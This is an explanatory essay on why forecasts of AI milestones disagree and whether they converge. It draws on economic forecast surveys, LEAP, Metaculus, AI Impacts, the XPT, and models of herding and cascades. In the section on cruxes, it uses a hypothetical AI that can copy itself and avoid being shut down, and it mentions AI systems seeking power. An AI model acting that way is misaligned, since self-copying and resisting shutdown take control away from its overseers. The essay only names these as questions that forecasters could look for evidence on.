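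People can come to agree about the near future without agreeing about the distant one. *Compatible Measures and Merging* shows that in many cases that don't meet Blackwell and Dubins's condition, predictions of near-future events can still become close at nearly all times. AI forecasters could likewise come to agree about next year's benchmarks but not about the milestone.

The usual results on learning from shared evidence also assume that people know how likely each observation would be if a given theory were true. This assumption may be the hardest for AI forecasters to meet. In *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2008) show that even a tiny amount of uncertainty about these likelihoods can leave people with substantially different beliefs after infinitely many observations.

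For example, suppose AI keeps passing 80% of new benchmarks. The milestone may be near and the benchmarks good tests of it, or the milestone may be far off and the benchmarks too easy. Both theories predict an 80% pass rate, so further results can't distinguish them. If Ines starts out thinking the first theory is three times as likely as the second, and Tom thinks the reverse, a thousand more benchmarks won't change either view. Only a different kind of evidence, such as what happens when companies try to replace workers, could bring their views closer.

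The same result can even create a disagreement. Suppose Ines and Tom both think there is a 50% chance that the milestone is near, and then AI passes a difficult test. Ines had given AI a 90% chance of passing if the milestone was near and 30% if it wasn't, so she moves to 75%. Tom thought AI was likely to pass, and equally likely either way, so he stays at 50%.

### What happens to economic forecasts as their date approaches

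Economists forecast the same quantities every year, so researchers can track how disagreement changes as each deadline approaches. Each month the survey firm Consensus Economics asks private-sector forecasters to predict US economic growth and inflation for the current and next calendar years. Each year's figures therefore get 24 rounds of forecasts. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, analyzed the forecasts for 1991 to 2008, which averaged 26 forecasters per round. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation across forecasters, in percentage points.

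| Months until the end of the target year | Growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The dispersion of growth forecasts barely fell in the first year, but it fell by four-fifths in the second. Part of this drop is the deadline effect, because six months before the target year ends, half of that year has already happened.

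Patton and Timmermann compared disagreement across horizons to find out whether forecasters had different information or different priors or models, which disagreement at a single horizon can't show. Forecasters disagreed most at long range, which suggests that they had different views about the long-run averages of growth and inflation. Growth and inflation tend to return to those averages, and Patton and Timmermann estimate that less than a third of a signal about the current state of the economy carries over after 24 months. Forecasters who used the same model and differed only in what they knew about the present should therefore have agreed most at long range.

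In Patton and Timmermann's model, each forecaster combines a personal view of the long-run average with a forecast based on recent data. The weight on the personal view is

w = e² / (κ² + e²),

where e is the typical error of the data-based forecast and κ is a constant, which they estimate at about 0.55 for growth. Suppose two forecasters have the same data but hold long-run views that differ by one percentage point. If the data-based forecast is typically off by 1.5 points, w is 88% and their published forecasts differ by 0.88 points. If it is typically off by 0.3 points, w is 23% and the forecasts differ by 0.23 points. Most of the gap has disappeared, though neither person has changed their view of how the economy works.

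When Patton and Timmermann removed differences in private information from the model, it matched the growth forecasts about as well as before. When they instead removed differences in long-run views, it matched them badly at every horizon except the shortest. The evidence for differing long-run views is strong for growth (p < 0.001) and weaker for inflation (p = 0.04).

The evidence against private information is weaker than it sounds. In the growth model, its estimated size is zero, but the standard error is more than ten times that of any other parameter, so the estimate alone can't rule much out. The wide disagreement at 24 months is better evidence against it. The inflation model also failed an overall test of fit, because forecasters disagreed more in the last few months than it could explain. And Patton and Timmermann cannot tell whether a "long-run view" in this model comes from a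 different theory of the economy or just from using a different period of past data.

Individual forecasters also kept their leanings from year to year. Of those in the most optimistic third when forecasting growth more than 12 months ahead, 66% were in that third again the following year. For the most pessimistic third, the figure was 58%. If leanings didn't persist, both would be about 33%. Patton and Timmermann found no sign in 18 years of data that beliefs had converged. Forecasts for each year converged as that year ended, but the forecasters then disagreed again about the next year.

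*Learning and heterogeneity in GDP and inflation forecasts* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2010) models two main sources of disagreement: differences in prior beliefs and differences in how people interpret new public information. Forecasters with identical data can differ in either way. According to Patton and Timmermann, both this paper and Lahiri and Sheng's 2008 learning model show that relying on a long-run view when the data provide little information follows from ordinary Bayesian updating. Persistent disagreement at long range can therefore be rational.

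How much forecasters disagree also depends on the state of the economy. Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek (2009), in *Disagreement Among Forecasters in G7 Countries*, found that disagreement about growth, consumption, investment and unemployment rises by about 40% in recessions, measured by the range containing the middle half of the forecasts. If AI forecasts behave similarly, a year of surprising results could push them apart even as the milestone gets closer, and a quiet year alone could bring them together.

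### Why a single milestone is harder to study

Economists know how far each forecast was from its deadline, but forecasts of an AI milestone can be sorted by horizon only after the milestone arrives. Until then, nobody knows whether a forecast made today is two years ahead of it or forty. The milestone will also arrive only once, whereas Patton and Timmermann had 18 target years in which to check whether the same people consistently forecast high or low.

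The method for separating differences in information from differences in forecasting models also depends on growth and inflation returning to a long-run average. AI capabilities have no such average, so a piece of private news, such as an unreleased AI system's results, could change a forecast for 2040 as much as one for 2027. If AI forecasters disagree most about the distant future, as economists do, that doesn't show that their forecasting models differ, because they might just have different information.

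Part of the economists' design would work for short-range AI questions. A panel like LEAP could ask the same people every month to forecast AI's score on a benchmark at the end of the current year and the next, and repeat this for several years with new benchmarks. Researchers could then measure how much the forecasts converge as each deadline approaches, and check whether the same people always give higher forecasts than the rest. To study the causes of disagreement, they could give everyone the same packet of evidence, including any private results that companies are willing to release, and ask again. Any remaining disagreement would have to come from something other than unequal access to that evidence. But this would explain disagreement about the milestone itself only if the panel also forecast its date before and after reading the packet.

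## Whether AI forecasts from different sources have converged

Most forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner than they did a few years ago, but the main sources still give very different dates. The table below shows the latest forecast from each. The row for company leaders uses a remark Dario Amodei made at Davos in January 2026, reported in Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). A dash means the source gives no figure.

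| Source | Date of forecast | Milestone | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, via Portfolio | December 2024 | HLMI (machines do every task better and more cheaply than people) | – | 2042 | – |
| LEAP experts, via Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists, assuming they do so before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | – | 2047 | – |
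| Metaculus | October 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, the question with *Montezuma's Revenge* | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | "General" AI, a stricter set of four tests | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, assuming no deliberate slowdown | – | 2027 | – |
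| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | – | 35–65% before 2028 | – |
| Amodei, via Observer | January 2026 | AI does most software engineering from start to finish | – | "Six to 12 months" | – |

The quartiles show how uncertain each group's combined forecast is, not how much its members disagree. The LEAP row could show 2039, 2050 and 2065 whether every expert gave exactly those years or their medians were decades apart. The averaged curve from AI Impacts mixes uncertainty with disagreement, but researchers could separate them using the anonymized answers the group publishes.

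### Which rows can be compared

Only the two LEAP rows show forecasts made at the same time for the same question. Different milestones can still be compared if one includes the other, because the more demanding one can't arrive first. An AI that met the HLMI definition would also meet LEAP's definition of AGI, which covers only non-physical work and only 90% of the tasks in each occupation. Consistent forecasts would therefore put HLMI no earlier than LEAP's AGI, except for a few years' delay while the panel decides. Yet the AI Impacts researchers put HLMI in 2042, eight years before the LEAP experts' date for AGI.

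The real difference is larger, because the LEAP experts' 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that only an 80% chance. The chance of arrival by any earlier year is

P(by that year) = 0.80 × P(by that year, if before 2100).

The left side reaches 50% when the last term reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' 50% for 2050 and their 75% for 2065, so their unconditional median is roughly 2057. The same calculation puts their lower quartile at about 2042. These figures are approximate because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date.

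Differences in definition also don't explain the AI Futures Project's early dates. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat the best human experts, while LEAP's AGI has to beat only a 90th-percentile professional. Yet Lifland and his co-authors give the harder milestone a 35–65% chance before 2028, and the median LEAP expert gives the easier one about 20% by 2039 (0.80 × 25%). Timing may explain part of the gap, because LEAP ran its survey six months before METR reported on the pace of research at Anthropic.

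Metaculus's "general" AI can't be ranked against LEAP's in this way. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that the Metaculus definition requires robotic skills, which an AI could lack and still do every desk job. The definition also doesn't require AI to carry out long projects, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote work.

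Amodei's remark about software engineering doesn't conflict with any other row, since AI could automate most of that work decades before it could do everything else. But Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him as saying in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That description is close to LEAP's definition, so his earlier forecast conflicts with the LEAP experts' median, which is more than 20 years later.

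The XPT gives reason to be cautious about small differences between sources. In a survey just after the tournament, its superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that AGI, defined as AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labor, would arrive by 2070, although their central date for advanced AI was 2060. The experts gave AGI a 25% chance by 2070, although their central date for advanced AI was 2046. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* concludes that the participants' views appear inconsistent. AGI and advanced AI are different milestones, but many of the forecasts in the table also refer to different milestones.

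### Disagreement within the XPT

Participants in the XPT worked in teams for part of the tournament, so their forecasts show whether discussion brought their dates closer together. From June to October 2022, the standard deviation of median dates for advanced AI fell by 38% among the superforecasters and rose by 35% among the AI specialists. On the question of when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the standard deviation fell by 42% among the superforecasters and tripled among the specialists.

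The superforecasters' dates did move closer together. Four months is about 1% of a wait of nearly 40 years, so the passing of time can't explain a 38% drop in the spread. The drop could be explained if everyone had shortened their expected wait by the same proportion, but then the group's median would have had to start at about 2083 to finish at 2060. But the XPT used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions, so its superforecasters had a reason to match other people's forecasts as well as to learn from them.

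The rise among the specialists is weak evidence, because only nine of them gave a date and only five answered the Bostrom question. Suppose nine people have medians ranging from 2035 to 2070, with a standard deviation of 11 years. If the person at 2070 moves to 2085 and nobody else changes, the standard deviation can rise by 35%.

The superforecasters and the experts also remained far apart. Their central dates still differed by 14 years at the end of the tournament, and they disagreed more about AI than about any other subject.

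### Eight weeks of argument about risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people with opposite views of AI to find out why such disagreements last. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which also appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The project was about risk rather than dates, and its main question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the collapse of civilization) by 2100.

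The 22 participants formed two groups of eleven. The "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The "concerned" group were experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

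| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the two groups' forecasts narrowed by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. The ratio of their odds fell from about 330 to about 210, so they still disagreed almost completely. Many participants who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. People chosen for extreme views also tend to give milder answers when asked again, which may explain some of the drop from 25% to 20%. Measuring how much would require a comparison group that answered twice without any discussion.

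Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups had simply misunderstood each other, because each could summarize the other's arguments well. However, a reader commenting on the project noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

The groups differed more in their starting assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which would make a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones when they arrived, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. This group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

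The project asked two questions about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. They may still have expected it at different times, because a forecaster with a median date of 2035 and another with a median date of 2070 could both give 90% by 2100. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

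The concerned group and the skeptics agreed more about the very long run. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that AI would have severe effects within a thousand years, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. Much of their dispute over 2100 was therefore about when the harm would come.

### How much a question due in 2030 could settle

Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their views the most. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked these questions by *value of information*, which compares how much a person expects to learn from the answer with how much she would learn from finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

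The Brier score can illustrate the idea. Suppose Nora gives a catastrophe a 20% chance. Her expected Brier score is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, and the oracle would reduce it to zero. She also gives a 25% chance that testers will find, by 2030, an AI that can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If they do, she will raise her estimate of the risk to 38%. If they don't, she will lower it to 14%. Once she knows the answer, her expected score will be

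0.25 × (0.38 × 0.62) + 0.75 × (0.14 × 0.86) = 0.149.

The question removes 0.011 of the original 0.16, so it is about 7% as informative as the oracle. In the real project, at least half of each group found a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle.

The answer to a question can inform both sides without bringing their views closer together, so Rosenberg and colleagues also estimated how much an answer would narrow the disagreement. Answering one of the best questions would be expected to close 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair of participants, or about 5% of the gap.

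That is a small effect for one of the best questions available, but there is a mathematical reason to expect it. Suppose two people agree that a question has a probability q of resolving yes. Let g₁ be the gap between their risk estimates after a yes and g₀ the gap after a no. Each person's estimate today has to equal the average of her two later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. The gap today is therefore

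g = q × g₁ + (1 − q) × g₀.

Two people can expect the answer to a question to bring their forecasts closer only if they disagree about what the answer will be. If they agree on how likely a yes is, and a yes would narrow the gap between their forecasts, then a no would widen it by enough to cancel the expected narrowing.

Even then, the gap should shrink only a little if neither forecaster would change her mind much. Suppose Nora thinks a yes is 50% likely, and would move her forecast from 20% to 22.5% after a yes or 17.5% after a no. A skeptic thinks a yes is 10% likely, and would move her forecast from 0.12% to 0.6% after a yes or 0.07% after a no. An onlooker who thinks a yes is 30% likely expects the gap between their forecasts to fall from 19.9 percentage points to 18.8, a drop of 5% to 6%.

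The real participants mostly failed to find questions that met both conditions. One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous abilities like those in Nora's example. The skeptics wanted to see a real demonstration, while the concerned group would be reassured if years passed without one. The concerned group's other best questions were about research on keeping AI under control, and the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes for both groups.

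Forecasters who disagree about dates might converge more, because fast progress before 2030 is direct evidence about when a milestone will arrive but much weaker evidence about whether a very capable AI would kill people. The 5% figure therefore may not apply to dates.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public in LEAP

LEAP asked the same people in its first wave (summer 2025) and its eighth (April and May 2026) how much AI will have affected society by 2040. They answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium such as agriculture.

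| Average expected level | First wave | Eighth wave |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |
| Gap between experts and superforecasters | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Gap between experts and public | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Gap between superforecasters and public | 0.32 | 0.64 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, mostly because superforecasters raised their probabilities. By the eighth wave, the two groups' average probabilities were 35% and 34% for level 8, and 24% and 23% for level 9. The public's probabilities hardly changed, so the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled.

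The narrowing could still be due to chance. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 26% moved by more than one level, 15% upwards and 11% downwards. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9 levels. LEAP has about 60 superforecasters, so the standard error of the 0.19 narrowing is at least 0.13. Chance alone would produce a change that large at least one time in seven.

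LEAP's experts and superforecasters also look close on AGI, which they expect in 2050 and 2047 respectively. In the XPT, four years earlier, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. LEAP's superforecasters also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2028, two years earlier than the experts and nine years earlier than the public. This suggests that superforecasters have largely stopped being the more cautious group. The comparison with the XPT is loose, though, because the milestones differ and LEAP recruited a different and much broader set of experts.

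Similar group medians can also hide large disagreements within each group. In 2025, LEAP asked its experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of them put it at 81% or higher and another quarter at 30% or lower. The odds at 81% are about ten times the odds at 30%. OpenAI's solution in September 2026 settled that question, but the same experts may still disagree about AGI.

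### The specialists' much earlier dates

People who build detailed models of AI progress expect the major milestones much sooner than LEAP's experts do. In their November update, Lifland and his co-authors used several methods to forecast when AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers. Their main model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. Extending recent trends in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The results span about a year and a half, although the methods rely on much of the same evidence.

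Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have not always been so close. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts Automated Coder, the group's name for the point at which a company would rather fire its programmers than give up AI for coding. Between January and April, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, from early 2032 to mid-2030. The gap between them stayed at about two years, but the time remaining until Lifland's median rose from 1.6 to 1.9 times the time remaining until Kokotajlo's.

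By August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would be able to replace human AI researchers before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. Both medians are now in 2027, so they are less than a year apart. The year alone is not enough to tell whether their expected waits are also closer in proportion. They still disagree about Top-Expert-Dominating AI, giving it chances of 35% and 65%, which differ by a factor of more than three in odds.

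Other close followers of the field are less sure about 2027. Zvi, a blogger who covers AI, puts the chance that an AI will be able to take over AI research that year at somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. Naam thinks the projections are wrong because they rely on benchmarks. Mother Jones reports that some observers who used to be more skeptical have partly changed their minds, but also that the people giving the most alarming forecasts are a small group who often know one another.

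Forecasts from AI researchers in general still vary widely, partly because researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

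| When will AGI arrive? | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% |
| Never | 3.9% |
| Any other answer | 30.1% |

The sample is small, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a spread this wide. More than half of the researchers also thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. Some company leaders, such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, agree with the first row. If they and the people who expect AGI in 2050 mean different things by the term, better evidence about AI progress won't bring them into agreement.

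### Moving together without moving closer

Forecasters can all change their dates in the same direction without agreeing any more than before. To separate the two kinds of movement, write each person's expected wait as

ln(wait) = group average + personal difference.

A change in the group average can shift all the forecasts together, but forecasters converge only when the differences between them shrink. Suppose one person expects to wait four years for an AI milestone and another expects to wait 20. If both shorten their forecasts by a year, the gap stays at 16 years but the ratio of their waits rises from 5 to 6.3. If both halve their waits, the gap falls to eight years but the ratio stays at 5. They converge on both measures only if the second person shortens their wait by a larger proportion than the first.

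FutureSearch tracks the direction of these changes for people who have published at least two dated forecasts with a range. Between 2023 and early 2025, most of them moved their forecasts earlier, with a few exceptions, such as Tamay Besiroglu. During 2025, most of those who changed their forecasts moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who updated moved to earlier dates.

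This is good evidence that forecasters moved in the same direction, but it can't show that their forecasts got closer together. All three changes in the example above would or could count as "everyone moved sooner." The tracker also picks up people who publish new dates, and people who see no reason to change their forecasts have less reason to publish.

In the AI Impacts surveys, a change of scale is easy to mistake for convergence. Each recent round included questions about both HLMI and the automation of all occupations, and the two answers seem to have been getting closer.

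| Survey round | Years until HLMI | Years until all occupations | Gap in years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 37 | 142 | 105 | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 24 | 93 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 18 | 74 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap between the expected dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the automation of all occupations nearly halved in two years because respondents shortened both waits in proportion. They still expected to wait about four times as long for the second as for the first, so the inconsistency remained.

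The forecasts of the AI Impacts researchers and Metaculus changed in a similar way. In 2022 the researchers' median for HLMI was 2059, and in October of that year Metaculus's median for general AI was 2040. By early 2025 these medians had fallen to 2042 and about 2031. The gap shrank from 19 years to 11, but the researchers' expected wait went from about twice as long as the Metaculus forecasters' to about three times as long.

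The size of that change depends on the starting month, because Metaculus's median fell very quickly in 2022. Caviola and Saad give the January median as 2055, only four years from the researchers' date. Starting from January would make the gap between the two sources appear to have grown in years as well as in proportion. Neither trend shows how much individuals changed their minds, because different people answer each AI Impacts survey and the Metaculus crowd also changes.

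Since then, Metaculus's median date for general AI had risen to 2033 by February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, and fallen to November 2030 by October. AI Impacts has not published newer answers to compare with it.

### Where dispersion fell, held or grew

| Forecasts compared | Period | Change | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters with one another | June–October 2022 | Standard deviation of dates down 38% | Fell |
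| XPT AI specialists with one another | June–October 2022 | Standard deviation of dates up 35% | Grew, but only nine people |
| Concerned and skeptical groups, on risk | April–May 2023 | Odds from 330 times apart to 210 | Barely fell |
| AI Impacts researchers and Metaculus | 2022 to early 2025 | Ratio of waits from about 2 to 3 | Grew in proportion, fell in years |
| LEAP experts and superforecasters, on impact | 2025 to 2026 | Gap from 0.36 to 0.17 levels | Fell, possibly by chance |
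| LEAP superforecasters and public, on impact | 2025 to 2026 | Gap from 0.32 to 0.64 levels | Grew |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, on Automated Coder | January–April 2026 | About two years apart throughout | Held in years, grew in proportion |
| AI Futures Project and LEAP experts, on AGI | 2026 | LEAP has one date for AGI so far | Unknown |

The last comparison matters most to anyone choosing between a date in the next few years and one in the 2050s. Between August and November, Lifland's expected wait for AI that can replace human AI researchers fell from about four years to at most about 13 months. LEAP's experts may also have moved their forecasts earlier since May, but to match that proportional cut, their unconditional median would have to move from 2057 to about 2035. If they move by less than that, the two groups will be further apart in proportion than they were in the spring, even though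 both expect AGI sooner.

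## Telling skill from herding and shared information

Between August and November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier within a few weeks of one another. They may have independently weighed the same good evidence or relied on the same flawed evidence, or some may have followed the others. The published dates could be the same in all three cases.

Suppose ten forecasters have a median of 2035 for a milestone, and all ten move to 2030 after a report claims that AI research has doubled in speed. They have learned something if the report is right, but they all share its error if it measured the wrong thing. If only two of them read the report and the other eight copied those two, the ten forecasts represent only two opinions.

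### How a hundred forecasters can count as two

The formula for the effective number of questions also works for people. If the errors of 100 forecasters have an average correlation of 0.5, they are worth

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 2

independent forecasters.

Suppose each person's date is typically off by ten years, and half of the variance comes from a mistake that everyone shares. The shared and personal mistakes then each have a standard deviation of about 7.1 years. Averaging 100 forecasts shrinks the personal part to about 0.7 years but doesn't reduce the shared part, so the average is still off by about 7.1 years. The average of just two forecasts with independent ten-year errors would be just as accurate, since 10/√2 is also about 7.1.

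Nobody could detect the shared mistake from the 100 dates alone. The dates have a spread of 7.1 years, so someone who assumed the forecasters were independent would conclude that the average was off by only 0.7 years, a tenth of the true error. Recruiting another thousand people who have read the same things wouldn't help. Adding a second group of 100 whose shared mistake was unrelated to the first group's would reduce the error to five years.

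### How following others can hide evidence

People can end up copying one another even if they care only about being right. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how in a 1992 paper on what they called *informational cascades*. In their model, people make the same yes-or-no choice one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not why.

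Suppose a series of foundations must decide whether to plan for AGI by 2030, and each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. The first foundation follows its evidence. The second makes the same choice if its evidence agrees. If its evidence disagrees, the two cancel out and it tosses a coin. If both say yes and the third has evidence for no, the first yes cancels that evidence and the second is still some evidence for yes, so the third should also say yes. The fourth therefore learns nothing from the third's choice and is in the same position, as is every foundation after it.

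With evidence this good, the cascade ends in the wrong answer about 25% of the time, however many foundations join. If 99 of them had shared their evidence and gone with the majority, they would almost never have been wrong. Each foundation in the cascade acts sensibly, but the others never learn what evidence the third and later foundations had.

Cascades are also fragile. Everyone can work out that a long run of yeses may rest on only two pieces of evidence, so one moderately convincing public report can reverse it. A sudden collective change of mind therefore doesn't show that the new evidence was overwhelming.

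The model fits AI dates only loosely, because a date conveys more than a yes or a no. If contrary evidence leads someone to publish 2034 instead of 2030, readers can tell that she had some reason for the later date. A cascade is more likely when people reduce their views to a label such as "short timelines", or describe them by reference to someone else's. For example, one reader of the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update on LessWrong placed their own forecasts between Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's. After checking the numbers, the reader reported being close to Lifland on two milestones, and added that these views were not very stable.

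### Reputation can pull either way

Forecasters may also follow others to protect their reputations, which is herding in the strict sense. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein make this argument about managers choosing investments. Able managers tend to see the same thing because they all see the truth, while less able managers make unrelated mistakes. A manager who agrees with a colleague therefore looks more able, and if both are wrong, they can share the blame.

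A simple example shows how strong this reputational pressure can be. Suppose half of all forecasters are able and always read the evidence the same way, while the rest give random answers to a yes-or-no question. Two forecasters answer it before anyone knows the outcome. If they agree, the chance that a given one of them is able rises from 50% to 60%. If they disagree, it falls to 33%. Until the outcome is known, an audience can observe only whether the forecasters agree, so the pressure could be unusually strong for a milestone that may be decades away.

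Contests create the opposite incentive. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen show that forecasters competing for a prize should exaggerate whatever sets them apart. Suppose ten people must name the year of a milestone, and those who are right split the prize. They all think 2030 has a 20% chance and 2035 a 10% chance. If nine name 2030, the tenth's expected share of the prize is 2% if she also names 2030 and 10% if she names 2035, even though she thinks 2030 is more likely.

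Metaculus tournaments contain a mild version of this incentive. The Metaculus Peer score measures how much better a forecaster did than the others on a question, and the prize is proportional to the square of the forecaster's total score. A guaranteed total of 10 therefore earns 100 units of prize money, while an even gamble between 0 and 20 earns 200 on average. Metaculus considers the rule essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions, because luck then has little effect on the total. The rule is less safe for AI questions, since a forecaster can gamble on fast progress in all of them at once. Metaculus sometimes reduces this problem by giving strongly correlated questions less weight.

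We can't assume that public forecasters herd. A researcher who wants colleagues to take her seriously may move her forecast date closer to theirs, while a writer who wants attention may move his further from other people's. Four tests can help show which is happening.

### Overshooting the consensus

In *Who Herds?* (2006), Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati tested whether financial analysts herd when they forecast company earnings. They counted how often forecasts overshot, meaning that a forecast above the consensus was also above the outcome, or one below the consensus was also below the outcome. Unbiased forecasts overshoot half the time. Herding makes overshooting rarer because it moves forecasts towards the consensus.

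Suppose the consensus for a benchmark score is 60%, and a forecaster's honest median is 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Her forecast will be too high half the time if she reports 70%, 31% of the time if she herds and reports 65%, and 69% of the time if she exaggerates and reports 75%.

The test works well even when a surprise affects every forecaster, which matters for AI. In a year when every score comes in five points higher than honest forecasters expect, people above the consensus will overshoot 31% of the time, and people the same distance below it will overshoot 69% of the time. The two rates average 50%, so the surprise cancels out. Bernhardt and his co-authors found that analysts did the opposite of herding, making forecasts that were too far from the consensus in the direction of their private information.

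Attention-seeking is one possible explanation for that result. A forecaster who never looks at the consensus will also overshoot too often, because she ignores the evidence it contains. The test measures whether people give the consensus too much or too little weight, but not why.

Distinguishing a true rate of 40% from 50% with 80% power takes about 190 independent forecasts. The test also requires outcomes and a record of the consensus at the time of each forecast.

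### How much beliefs should move

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, 2021) describes a test that can start before any outcome is known. It works because people who update correctly should become more certain, on average, when they change their minds.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability p today and will give it probability q tomorrow. As in the calculation for cruxes, p has to equal the average of her possible values of q. It follows that

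E[(q − p)²] = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)],

where E means the average over what she might learn. The left side is her expected squared movement. The right side is the expected fall in p(1 − p), which measures uncertainty and is largest at 50%. The same equality holds for a whole series of forecasts after adding up the squared movements.

Here is a forecaster who moves from 20% to 50%, then to 25%, then to 60%.

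| Forecast | Squared movement | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | – | 0.1600 |
| 50% | 0.0900 | 0.2500 |
| 25% | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 60% | 0.1225 | 0.2400 |
| Whole series | 0.2750 | Up 0.0800 |

She moved a lot and ended up less certain than she began. Her excess movement is 0.275 − (−0.08) = 0.355.

A single series can't establish overreaction, even if it looks like this one, because a rational forecaster's squared movement and fall in uncertainty are equal only on average. If she is at 20% and about to learn the answer, her uncertainty will fall by 0.16 whatever happens. Her squared movement will be 0.64 if the event happens, for an excess of 0.48, and 0.04 if it doesn't, for an excess of −0.12. Both outcomes are consistent with rational forecasting, and the excess averages zero. The rule also puts only a weak limit on the series in the table. A rational forecaster who starts at 20% has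 an expected total movement of at most 0.16, which by itself allows a movement of 0.275 or more up to 58% of the time.

A positive average excess over many questions means that people are reacting too strongly. Herding can cause this. For example, a forecaster reads a report and revises her forecast, sees five others revise theirs because of the same report, and then revises hers again as if she had found five new pieces of evidence. But she could also have overreacted to the report on her own, and the test can't distinguish between these two causes.

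A negative average suggests that people update late. Going from 20% to 100% in one step gives a squared movement of 0.64, while eight steps of ten points give a total of 0.08. Slow steps can be rational when evidence arrives slowly, so only the average over many questions counts.

### Bias, information and noise

Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers separated three sources of forecasting error in *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021). Bias is a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the part of a forecast that varies with what will happen, and noise is variation unrelated to it. Their statistical model treats each forecast as based on hidden signals and estimates the three quantities from many resolved questions, usually to compare two groups of forecasters.

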